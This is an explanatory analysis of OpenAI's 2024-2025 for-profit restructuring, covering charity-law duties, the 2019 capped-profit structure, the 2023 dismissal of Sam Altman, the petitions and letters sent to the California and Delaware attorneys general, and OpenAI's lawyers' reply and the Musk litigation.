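# OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, 2024 to 2025: outside legal and governance analyses of the nonprofit's control

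## How OpenAI was controlled before 2024 and what charity law required

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a charity in December 2015, and that charity has controlled a business since 2019. In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the charity's control. After long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it completed a restructuring in October 2025 in which the charity kept control in a changed form. Former employees, advocacy groups and law professors argued about the plan throughout, and they disagree about how much control the charity kept.

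From here on, "the nonprofit" means OpenAI, Inc., a charity incorporated in Delaware that has called itself the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. "The company" means the for-profit business beneath it, which builds and sells the AI models. Most of the dispute is about whether the nonprofit's board can stop the company if it is about to do something unsafe, such as releasing a dangerous model.

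### The charity of 2015

The founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, feared that Google would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In a May 2015 email, Altman proposed that the technology should belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and that staff would get startup-like pay if the project worked. OpenAI (2025) later told California's attorney general that the founders had thought a public charity was the most effective vehicle for their mission. Musk pledged $1 billion, according to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against him. In an April 2025 letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former employees, academics and nonprofit groups, put actual donations at $130.5 million.

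OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, has the certificate of incorporation and the first bylaws attached. Under the certificate, the corporation's purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and no private person was to gain from the corporation. Its property was "irrevocably" dedicated to those purposes. If it dissolved, any assets left after paying its debts had to go to another charity or to a government.

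The corporation had no stock, and so no shareholders to elect its directors. Under the bylaws of January 2016, the sitting directors were the only voting members. They alone could choose new directors, remove existing ones with or without cause, and amend the bylaws. A majority of the directors made a quorum, a majority of those present could act, and meetings required only 48 hours' notice. Officers served "at the pleasure of the Board". Between one and seven people therefore had complete legal control, subject only to a court or an attorney general.

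An amendment in April 2020 changed the stated purpose to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which OpenAI calls its mission. In the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it instead. OpenAI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", but a scholar of nonprofits writing in The Conversation noticed that the 2024 filing left out "safely". Lawyers look for a charity's purpose in its certificate and use other documents as evidence of what the certificate means, so the omission probably matters less than it seems to, though it doesn't help anyone who wants to argue that an unsafe release breaches the purpose.

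### The company of 2019 and who managed it

By 2019 donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI needed. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars, and that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance. It set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and had put in more than $13 billion by 2024, but it never got a seat on the nonprofit's board.

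In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply capital and share in the profits, while the general partner runs the business. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI GP LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary that ran OpenAI LP as its general partner. OpenAI GP LLC also managed a second company, in which OpenAI LP held the majority and Microsoft 49 percent. The board's authority came from controlling the manager at each level, and it would have been the same with a much smaller financial stake. Aprill and colleagues inferred from a tax disclosure that the nonprofit's ownership interest was 50 percent or less.

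Every investor and employee agreed that the company's duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI warned in a box at the front of the paperwork that the partnership might never make a profit, and that the general partner could put all of the partnership's cash into research without owing the limited partners anything. OpenAI raised billions of dollars from investors on these terms, though it also advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

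This structure had two separate protections, and a later structure could keep one and lose the other. The first was a contractual duty on the people running the company to put the mission first, as the charity's directors had to. The second was the board's power to manage the company. A board with that power can cancel a launch itself, whereas a board that only elects the managers has to persuade or replace them. The exact extent of the management power is hard to know. Not For Private Gain (2025) acknowledged in a follow-up letter that May that the operating agreement listing the specific powers was not public. The claim of "full control" therefore rests on OpenAI's own descriptions and the excerpts it chose to release.

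OpenAI added conflict-of-interest rules that allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership and barred those directors from voting where investors' interests and the mission might diverge. When asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose), Brockman said it needed to write its own rules, and he cited a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. The safeguards he listed included a majority-independent board and the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

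Control also helped the nonprofit protect its tax exemption. A charity that puts its assets into a business with profit-seeking partners can endanger its exemption if the business ends up serving the partners. Aprill and colleagues cite a 2003 federal appeals court decision, *St. David's Health Care System v. United States*, in which the judges were willing to presume that such a partnership furthers the charity's purpose if the charity retains control. In its 2021 tax filing, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service that it controlled the partnership through the general partner, and that the partnership agreement put the charitable purposes ahead of profits. Aprill and colleagues saw these as overlapping safeguards, but thought they would be worth nothing if the directors failed to do their duty.

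### What a charity's directors owe, and to whom

All corporate directors owe fiduciary duties. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention. Directors of a business owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the organisation in light of its charitable purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the leading Delaware case, the state's Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Such a charity has no power to act in ways that clearly threaten those goals, even if disinterested directors approve.

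An OpenAI director who thought a model too dangerous to release therefore had no competing duty to investors. The board could consider investors' interests when that served the mission, for instance because research costs money, but it could not put them ahead of the mission.

That duty is strong, but it leaves directors wide discretion. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the theory that an organisation behind the frontier has little influence over it. A director who sincerely believes this can approve almost any commercial step as a service to humanity, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Aprill and colleagues noted in 2024 that no easily measured outcome, such as a missed payment to the nonprofit, would show that the company had started to work for profit instead of the purpose.

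The law is stricter about how a charity uses its property. Donors give on the understanding that the charity will use their money for its stated purpose, and the directors cannot later redirect it to another. In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), the Delaware court held that a charitable corporation must not divert even an unrestricted gift from the purposes for which it exists. California's courts take a similar position. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the court accepted that many charitable purposes might benefit the public, but still confined contributions to the purposes for which the charity had received them.

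Directors can amend a charity's purposes or dissolve it, through procedures that typically require notice to charity regulators. Aprill and colleagues are sure that the assets the charity already holds must remain charitable. They are less certain that the assets must stay with OpenAI's particular purpose. That depends on the state and on the restrictions attached to each asset, though some Delaware case law suggests the assets must. A nonprofit that swapped its control of an AI company for a large endowment for hospitals would still be a charity, but it would no longer pursue its original purpose. Federal tax law would do little to prevent this, since the IRS mostly checks whether a charity has some valid exempt purpose, and a sale of assets at fair market value can satisfy that test.

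### Who can enforce the duty

Shareholders can sue the directors of a business who betray them. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all of humanity, and members of the public generally have no standing to sue its directors in the Delaware courts. The attorney general acts on the public's behalf instead. *Oberly* places the burden of protecting a charity's beneficiaries "unambiguously" on that office.

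Few people other than public officials can sue to enforce a charity's duties. Aprill and colleagues thought that directors who had lost their seats might be able to sue the remaining ones on the charity's behalf, but they also noted that Delaware reserves such suits for a charity's members. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, a director's membership ended with the directorship. If later bylaws kept that rule, the former directors, who would know the most about a breach and have the strongest motive to sue, would have lost their standing along with their seats. A Delaware court can authorise another party to sue but rarely does. Enforcement is therefore left mostly to public officials, who, according to Aprill and colleagues, have depleted budgets and, in Delaware, a remarkably hands-off tradition.

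Under the 2019 structure, the attorney general's authority extended to the company through the nonprofit's board, because the office supervised the nonprofit's directors and those directors managed the company. The charity's board therefore had to answer for a reckless decision by the company. Removing the board's power to manage the company would reduce the attorney general's authority over it, a point that Not For Private Gain discussed at length in both letters.

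The nonprofit incorporated in Delaware but works in California, so both states are involved. Any charity that holds charitable assets or does business in California must register with the state's attorney general, wherever it incorporated. OpenAI registered in August 2017, from an address in Mountain View. California's Government Code makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts in the state and protecting their assets. But under the internal affairs doctrine, questions about a corporation's inner workings, such as who sits on its board, belong to the state of incorporation, here Delaware. Aprill and colleagues wrote only that California "may" have authority over the assets located there.

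So California's claim is strongest on questions about what has happened to the charity's property and weakest on questions about how the board should run itself. Handing over control of the company would raise both kinds of question, which is one reason it made sense for the two offices to work together.

### How a public benefit corporation differs

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not give the benefit priority, and the board decides how to weigh the three. Profit is therefore one of the ends a PBC's directors serve, whereas a charity's directors may pursue it only as a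 means to the charity's purpose.

Enforcement is different as well. Section 367 allows a suit over the balance only by shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2 percent of the shares, with a lower bar for companies listed on an exchange. Members of the public cannot bring one, and an attorney general has no direct authority over a PBC board that chooses profit over purpose. The May letter from Not For Private Gain, whose signatories include Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs, described the obligation as toothless. In more than a decade of the Delaware law, it could point to no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a company's public benefit. Most shareholders big enough to sue would rather have the money. (A charity with a large block of shares could be an exception, if it had the will.)

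Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions, but even a majority of the votes does not let a shareholder manage the company. Delaware's Supreme Court has called such control "often latent and indirect". Not For Private Gain argues that even firing directors might not change what the board decides. If the nonprofit fired the PBC's directors for approving a profitable but risky launch, the successors it elected would have the same duty to balance. They might conclude that this duty requires the same launch, even knowing that they would be fired too.

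This seems somewhat overstated. Directors have a great deal of discretion in how they balance interests, and a determined nonprofit could look for cautious people who would use it. But it is right that the power to appoint directors does not change their duties. Changing those duties requires the company to amend its certificate of incorporation, which Delaware law permits.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

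On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Sutskever, Tasha McCauley, the technology entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman. The four wrote in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Under the 2016 bylaws, the board could remove an officer without cause, and four of the six directors were a large enough majority to do it. They did not have to ask Microsoft or any other investor, because the structure was designed to give investors no say.

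People still disagree about why the board fired Altman. The *New York Times* reported at the time that some directors thought he was too focused on expansion at the expense of safety. Toner wrote that the issue was the board's ability to supervise the company. An independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, former directors described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and "resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. On this evidence, the firing tested whether the board could replace the person running the company, not whether it could block a dangerous product, though a board that cannot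 replace him would also find it hard to give him orders about a product launch.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive but could not keep him out, and four days later he was returning to the job. About 95 percent of employees had threatened to leave unless he came back. Many of them had a financial interest in the company's valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, and a sale of existing shares was pending. Microsoft had also immediately moved to hire Altman and Brockman.

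The directors gave way because the company's value lay in its employees, who could resign, even though no court had overruled the board and no shareholder could have outvoted it. Those employees had all signed papers putting the mission ahead of their own financial stakes, but agreeing to accept lower returns did not commit them to stay. One can reasonably argue that the directors' duty by then required them to reinstate Altman, since a charity that hopes to steer AGI through a company cannot do so if the company has no staff. But the same argument would justify giving in to any threat of mass resignation, including one against a board that had just halted an unsafe release.

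Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had gathered so much power inside the company and in Silicon Valley that he "was in charge and not the board". Another interpretation, more favorable to the structure, is that the directors handled the firing badly. Some witnesses at the 2026 trial blamed poor legal advice for the firing, while the experts in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. A better-prepared board, with an explanation ready and a successor the staff would follow, might have held out. One episode can't rule that out, though employees and Microsoft would have had the same incentives.

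The board's membership changed immediately. Of the independent directors who had voted for removal, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce chief executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft, which previously had no representative on the board, got a non-voting observer. Aprill and colleagues doubted whether the new board could, or would want to, advance the charitable purposes. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit's own subsidiary now effectively controlled it, and whether he should seek to dissolve the nonprofit. Taylor and D'Angelo are still on the board, and Altman has rejoined it, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

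## The December 2024 plan and the petitions against it

Thirteen months after the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that the company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and the mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the company for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

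The nonprofit's board would have lost its power to manage the company, and the people running it would no longer have had to put the mission first. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder. It could have voted against directors or sued them, but it could not have stopped them from releasing a dangerous model.

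Miles Brundage, who used to head OpenAI's AI policy work, saw "red flags" in the proposal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI hadn't explained who would hold the voting rights. He also worried that a well-funded nonprofit alongside it would give the PBC an excuse to become a "normal company", when he thought the mission should govern its decisions on pricing and safety.

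OpenAI also did not say what would happen to the caps on investors' returns or how the new structure would treat AGI. Under the existing terms, investors had no claim on the profits from AGI, and Fortune (2024) expected both that exception and the caps to change. OpenAI wrote that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". The nonprofit's right to govern AGI depended on someone deciding that a particular system was AGI, and if the mission is continuous, that decision may never be made.

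### OpenAI's reasons and its investors' terms

OpenAI's main reason for the plan was the need to raise money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By late 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at that scale.

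OpenAI also objected that the board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. This was true, but the 2019 structure was designed to keep the board from doing so.

OpenAI's remaining complaint was that the structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the company. Not For Private Gain replied that the nonprofit was already free to make grants, and had given away more than $10 million in its 2020 fiscal year and $2.6 million in 2023. OpenAI could fairly answer that these sums are tiny, and that a charity whose wealth is a claim on distant profits has little cash to give. Ordinary shares are easier to sell. That is a reason to change the nonprofit's financial interest, but it has no obvious bearing on who should run the company.

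Investors had already made their funding conditional on a restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) cites a *New York Times* report that this investment would convert into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. In an April 2025 court filing quoted by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI said that if it failed to simplify its capital structure, some investors could escape their funding commitments or demand their money back with interest. Repaying them would have been difficult, because OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that tens of billions of dollars from the Japanese investor SoftBank also depended on the conversion.

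The nonprofit's board controlled the company when the company accepted the October terms. The directors either approved the terms or let management agree to them, and in both cases they made it very expensive for themselves to refuse a restructuring later. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to investigate, among other things, whether the board had formally approved a funding round with such terms, and on what information.

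On 6 December, three weeks before OpenAI published its plan, California deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI to ask how it intended to move assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, he cited the clause in OpenAI's certificate that protects its charitable assets and asked for an answer by 8 January. Many people then told the attorney general, Rob Bonta, what they thought he should do with the answer.

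### Why no price would be enough

The Not For Private Gain letter, dated 17 April 2025, went to Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings. Goldman (2025), reporting for *Fortune*, counted more than 30 signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The signatories included three Nobel laureates (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Lucian Bebchuk. A group of former OpenAI employees had made a related case in a court brief the week before the letter.

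They argued mainly that the nonprofit should not sell control of the company at any price. The nonprofit controlled one of the few organisations that might build AGI. If it sold that control, it would have to use the money to buy influence over AGI in some other way, and nobody is selling a comparable position at another leading AI company. Even a generous price would therefore leave the nonprofit less able to advance its purpose. On this argument, the directors could not lawfully agree to a sale, because they have a duty to advance that purpose.

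The signatories compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. An earlier court decision also supported their position. In 2002 the trust behind the Milton Hershey School wanted to sell its controlling interest in the chocolate company Hershey Foods. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to prevent the sale, and the court thought that even a premium for control would be inadequate compensation. That decision does not bind judges in Delaware or California, but OpenAI's nonprofit seems to have a better claim than the Hershey trust, because influence over AGI is central to its purpose, while the trust could run a school without controlling a chocolate company.

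OpenAI also was not offering to pay the nonprofit for control. The nonprofit would have exchanged one financial interest for another of supposedly equal value, which Not For Private Gain pointed out would not make it any richer. OpenAI had promised to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history, but did not estimate how much the nonprofit would lose by no longer running the company.

The letter also contains a list of six safeguards that the signatories thought were at risk:

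| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit is subordinate to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' returns have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumoured no |
| A majority of directors are independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
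| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI | Yes | Unknown |

Only the top two losses on the list follow directly from what OpenAI had announced. The rest depend on press reports, default rules and OpenAI's silence, so the signatories went a little further than their evidence when they wrote that the plan would eliminate "most, if not all" of the safeguards. However, OpenAI could have ended the uncertainty with a one-paragraph statement. The top two losses also matter most for stopping an unsafe release, because even an independent director of a PBC must consider shareholders' returns.

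The signatories also argued that the need to keep up with competitors did not justify the restructuring. Winning the AI race would serve OpenAI's mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI in front, which they doubted. They cited reports that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing, had failed to give a safety team the fifth of its computing power it had promised, and had pressed departing employees into severe non-disparagement agreements. They argued that OpenAI's legal duty to humanity set it apart from its rivals, and that it was proposing to give up that duty in order to beat them. If the fear was that a Chinese company would win, they said, OpenAI could hand its computers, staff and intellectual property to another American company.

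This argument is clever, but I doubt it would persuade anyone running an AI company. A decent response is that a leader with weak obligations might do more good than a scrupulous organisation that nobody listens to. That is an empirical question, and the signatories were right that OpenAI had not published any analysis of it.

Their narrower answer seems stronger. Investors had complained about the capital structure, especially the unfamiliar profit caps, but OpenAI never explained why fixing this required the nonprofit to give up control. It could have issued ordinary shares and left the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI announced a similar plan in May 2025, and by September investors reportedly valued the company at around $500 billion. It is therefore hard to believe that nonprofit control had been the obstacle.

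The signatories asked the attorneys general to halt the restructuring, but they did not think this would be enough, because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove those safeguards. They also wanted the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. They wanted a majority of the board to have no direct or indirect financial interest in the company, and the directors to have relevant expertise, their own staff and budget, and prompt answers from management. The attorneys general or an independent body would oversee these changes.

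### The petition for a valuation

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, had petitioned Bonta on 9 April, eight days before the letter. More than fifty organisations signed, including the California Endowment, the Omidyar Network and several unions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), a formal petition of this kind obliges the attorney general to respond, while an open letter does not.

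The petitioners accused OpenAI of having already broken the law. In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing resources into the company. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies argued that this transfer was permissible only because the nonprofit's board would control the business. In November 2023 the board tried to use its control and failed. On this view, the transfer had already lost its legal justification, and the December plan would end the board's formal control as well.

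The petitioners relied on press accounts to show that the board had been poorly informed even before the dismissal. Altman reportedly had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments, and had misled them about safety processes. The petitioners also wrote that the board learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, but the article they cited is about the launch of ChatGPT.

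The petitioners also challenged the 2020 change to the nonprofit's stated purpose. Shortly after Microsoft invested, the amendment removed the original certificate's promise to seek to open-source technology "for the public benefit when applicable". The petitioners argued that assets from before the amendment had to remain subject to the old purpose. This looks like their weakest claim, because a promise to "seek to" do something "when applicable" leaves the directors a lot of room, and the petitioners accepted that there are serious arguments against releasing powerful models openly.

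California had a precedent for what the petitioners wanted. When nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became for-profit in the 1990s, regulators made them pay the value of their charitable assets to new foundations. The Markup gives the example of Blue Cross of California, which transferred more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. One of the signatories, the California Wellness Foundation, was created through the conversion of the insurer HealthNet.

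The coalition therefore asked Bonta to stop the restructuring until he had determined the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities. The main figure in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* was "up to $300 billion", which was investors' valuation of the whole company. The nonprofit's share must have been worth less, since investors and employees also had large claims on the company.

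In January 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated was between 9 and 19 percent of the company. In February, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman rejected the bid immediately, but if it was serious, the reported stake was far too small. (The nonprofit eventually got a much larger one.) The petitioners had a good case that someone other than OpenAI should do the valuation.

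It is less clear what the independent charities should do with the money. The petitioners cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 case in which a California court did not allow a hospital charity to spend its assets on medical clinics, however desirable the clinics might be. If that rule applies to OpenAI's plan for health and education, it also applies to the foundations that would replace it, and they would have to work on making AGI safe and beneficial. The petition asks for the assets to serve the original mission, but the coalition's public statements are mostly about California communities and the public interest in general, and some of its members are organisations that might hope to receive a grant.

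### Public Citizen's case for dissolution

Public Citizen began writing to Bonta in January 2024, within weeks of Altman's return. It sent him four letters that year, and a fifth to both attorneys general ten days before OpenAI published its plan. It sent another in September 2025, after the plan had changed. It argued throughout that the nonprofit had lost real control of the company in November 2023, when, in its view, the company in effect fired the board.

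Public Citizen's September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* has the fullest recent evidence. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential, but by early 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws, including any that California and Delaware might pass. The nonprofit appointed Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior BlackRock executive, and its chair praised his record in complex commercial environments. OpenAI's venture arm was reportedly about to fund Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up that Altman, who sat on the nonprofit's board, would personally co-found. OpenAI also kept releasing human-like chatbots despite the danger of emotional dependence, particularly for young people.

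OpenAI behaved like a profit-seeking company, so Public Citizen inferred that the nonprofit was a "rubber stamp". The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because directors who sincerely wanted to keep OpenAI at the frontier might have approved all of these decisions, apart perhaps from Merge Labs. A case where the directors refused something management wanted would distinguish the two explanations, but neither side produced one.

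The point about negotiations is harder to answer, because the same board was responsible for both sides. If the nonprofit is to give up rights to the company in exchange for shares, somebody has to bargain for it. Public Citizen argued in an earlier letter that OpenAI could not represent both parties, and that the nonprofit's "history, culture and conflicts" made it unfit to manage the transition. Independent financial advisers can estimate what an asset is worth but can't decide whether the nonprofit ought to sell it.

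Public Citizen wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to independent charities. Failing that, it wanted the company to pay independent charities rather than the existing nonprofit, which it thought would otherwise become a corporate foundation promoting the company's interests. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, estimated in October 2024 that control of the company alone was worth at least $30 billion, about what the press later reported for the nonprofit's entire stake. Public Citizen thought the company should pay separately for removing the caps on investors' profits.

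### Keeping control or selling it

OpenAI's critics agreed that the December plan was bad, but their remedies were incompatible. EyesOnOpenAI would have accepted the restructuring once independent charities received the full value of the assets. Not For Private Gain treated the restructuring itself as the harm, even if charities were paid in full.

If the company were about to release a model that the nonprofit's directors considered dangerous, a nonprofit that had kept its old powers could forbid the release, and the attorneys general could hold its directors to their duty if they failed to act. If the nonprofit had sold its control and its money had gone to new foundations, those foundations could pay for research into the danger or campaign for a law against it, but the PBC's directors would decide whether to release the model. A large endowment would not change that, though it might do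 a lot of good in other ways.

But the power to forbid a release matters little if the directors would never use it, and Public Citizen's argument was stronger on this point. Not For Private Gain listed OpenAI's broken promises and conceded in a footnote that readers might take them as proof that the existing structure didn't work. It answered that an enforceable commitment at least gives somebody the means to object, and that if nobody has enforced it, the solution is to start. This is reasonable, but it requires attorneys general to intervene repeatedly in the management of an AI company on questions of technical risk, which neither office had done before.

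A proposal in Public Citizen's September letter would avoid the choice. By then the group was asking the attorneys general to transfer the nonprofit's controlling interest, not only its money, to independent charities. In principle, this would preserve the power to stop a release and give it to people with no ties to Altman or investors. It would also be extremely difficult. Public Citizen did not explain how a group of charities would direct an AI company, and employees who had threatened to leave when Altman was dismissed might well do so again.

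A demand for the full price of control makes sense only if the nonprofit is giving up control. Once OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control, it could use this concession to the critics who wanted that outcome as a defence against those who demanded payment.

### OpenAI's reply to the petition

It did so ten days later. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) is a 13-page letter to Bonta from two outside law firms. The newsletter Obsolete made the letter public when it obtained it and described it in *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*.

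The lawyers mainly argued that the petitioners were trying to stop something that was not going to happen. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the business. The lawyers said nobody was converting a charity into a business, so there was no control premium to calculate and the comparison with the health insurers of the 1990s was false. California also regulated the insurers' conversions under a statute specific to health facilities.

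They then argued that no charitable asset had gone missing. The nonprofit transferred its research and other property to the company in 2019. In return, it received the right to all profits above the caps and a capped equity stake worth, according to an independent valuation, the fair market value of what it gave up. It still held both interests, which were now its principal assets. In the cases the petitioners cited, telemarketers had raised money under false pretences or a charity had allegedly handed property to its own members for nothing. OpenAI's investors and employees, by contrast, had given cash or work in exchange for their interests.

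It is also not unusual for a charity to own a business that makes other people money. The lawyers gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that develops the Firefox browser and has partnered with Google and Yahoo. OpenAI needed such arrangements more than most charities, since GPT-3 had required over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier. Many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's structure. If OpenAI fell behind, AGI would belong to companies with no charitable mission. Since November 2023, the board had added independent directors and adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy.

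The lawyers were also right that some of OpenAI's opponents had selfish motives. Musk owned a competitor, and Meta, another competitor, had urged Bonta in a December letter to block the conversion. In April, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Bonta's office suspected Musk of wanting the charitable assets for his own purposes. But Musk's and Meta's motives don't tell us much about a coalition of foundations and unions, and an argument can be correct even if it suits Musk.

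The reply is fairly persuasive on the 2019 assets. If the valuation was sound, the nonprofit exchanged property for equity at a fair price and there was no diversion. But the lawyers did not give the figure or name the valuer. They wrote that OpenAI had reported the change to Bonta's office, citing an annual renewal form from November 2020, some twenty months after OpenAI announced the partnership. The petitioners had argued that California law required OpenAI to report the transfer itself. The lawyers also did not address the deleted open-source promise.

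They were less fair about the petition's account of the plan, calling it a misconception that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. The petitioners wrote this in April, when it accurately described the plan OpenAI had published in December. OpenAI later changed the plan, by its own account partly because of its talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

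The Mozilla comparison doesn't help much either, because Google and Yahoo were Mozilla's commercial partners, while OpenAI's investors had a claim on its profits and had made their money conditional on a new structure. The petitioners worried that such investors would end up directing the charity.

The bigger weakness is the lawyers' definition of control, a power to choose directors and veto a few fundamental changes. They acknowledged that those directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. This was less than the board's management power under the 2019 structure, yet the lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would "retain" control. Their list of its powers does not include halting the release of a model. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general that same month that the new proposal might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI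 had disclosed too little for anyone to be sure.

If the nonprofit lost some control, the petitioners' question about the price of that control still applies to the part it lost. OpenAI's lawyers could avoid the question only by defining the charitable assets as mainly equity interests, which leaves out the power to run the company.

The lawyers also told Bonta that the investments OpenAI had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes", which they offered as proof that OpenAI needed to restructure. The condition supports Public Citizen's case at least as well, because the directors were supposed to judge independently whether a restructuring served humanity, while billions of dollars depended on their deciding that it did.

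## The former employees' brief and the other filings in Musk v. OpenAI

While the petitioners were writing to the attorneys general, Elon Musk was asking a court to block the restructuring. He sued OpenAI first in California state court and later in federal court, as Fortune (2025) reported. A judge could order OpenAI to stop, to hand over internal documents and to have its executives testify under oath. An advocacy group and twelve former employees therefore tried to join the argument on Musk's side, although they had their own reasons for wanting the restructuring blocked.

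### Musk's claims and his right to sue

In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California counted 26 claims in Musk's lawsuit. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had won his donations by promising a charity that would put people ahead of profit. He said they had then built a network of for-profit companies in which Altman and Microsoft held large stakes. His AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, sued alongside him. Musk also named Bonta as a defendant, but only because Bonta had not yet answered an invitation to join as a plaintiff.

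Of Musk's claims, breach of charitable trust was the one that concerned who controls the company. A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property for a stated charitable purpose and the recipient must hold it for that purpose. If Musk's donations had created one, OpenAI could not use what it had built with them for private profit. If they were ordinary gifts, he had no more say over them than any other donor. The judge put the donations at more than $44 million, while press reports from the trial put them at $38 million.

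OpenAI replied that Musk had no right to sue. He had left the board in February 2018, Zilis had left in March 2023, and the attorney general normally enforces a charity's duties. The judge reached different conclusions on Musk's right to sue for different claims.
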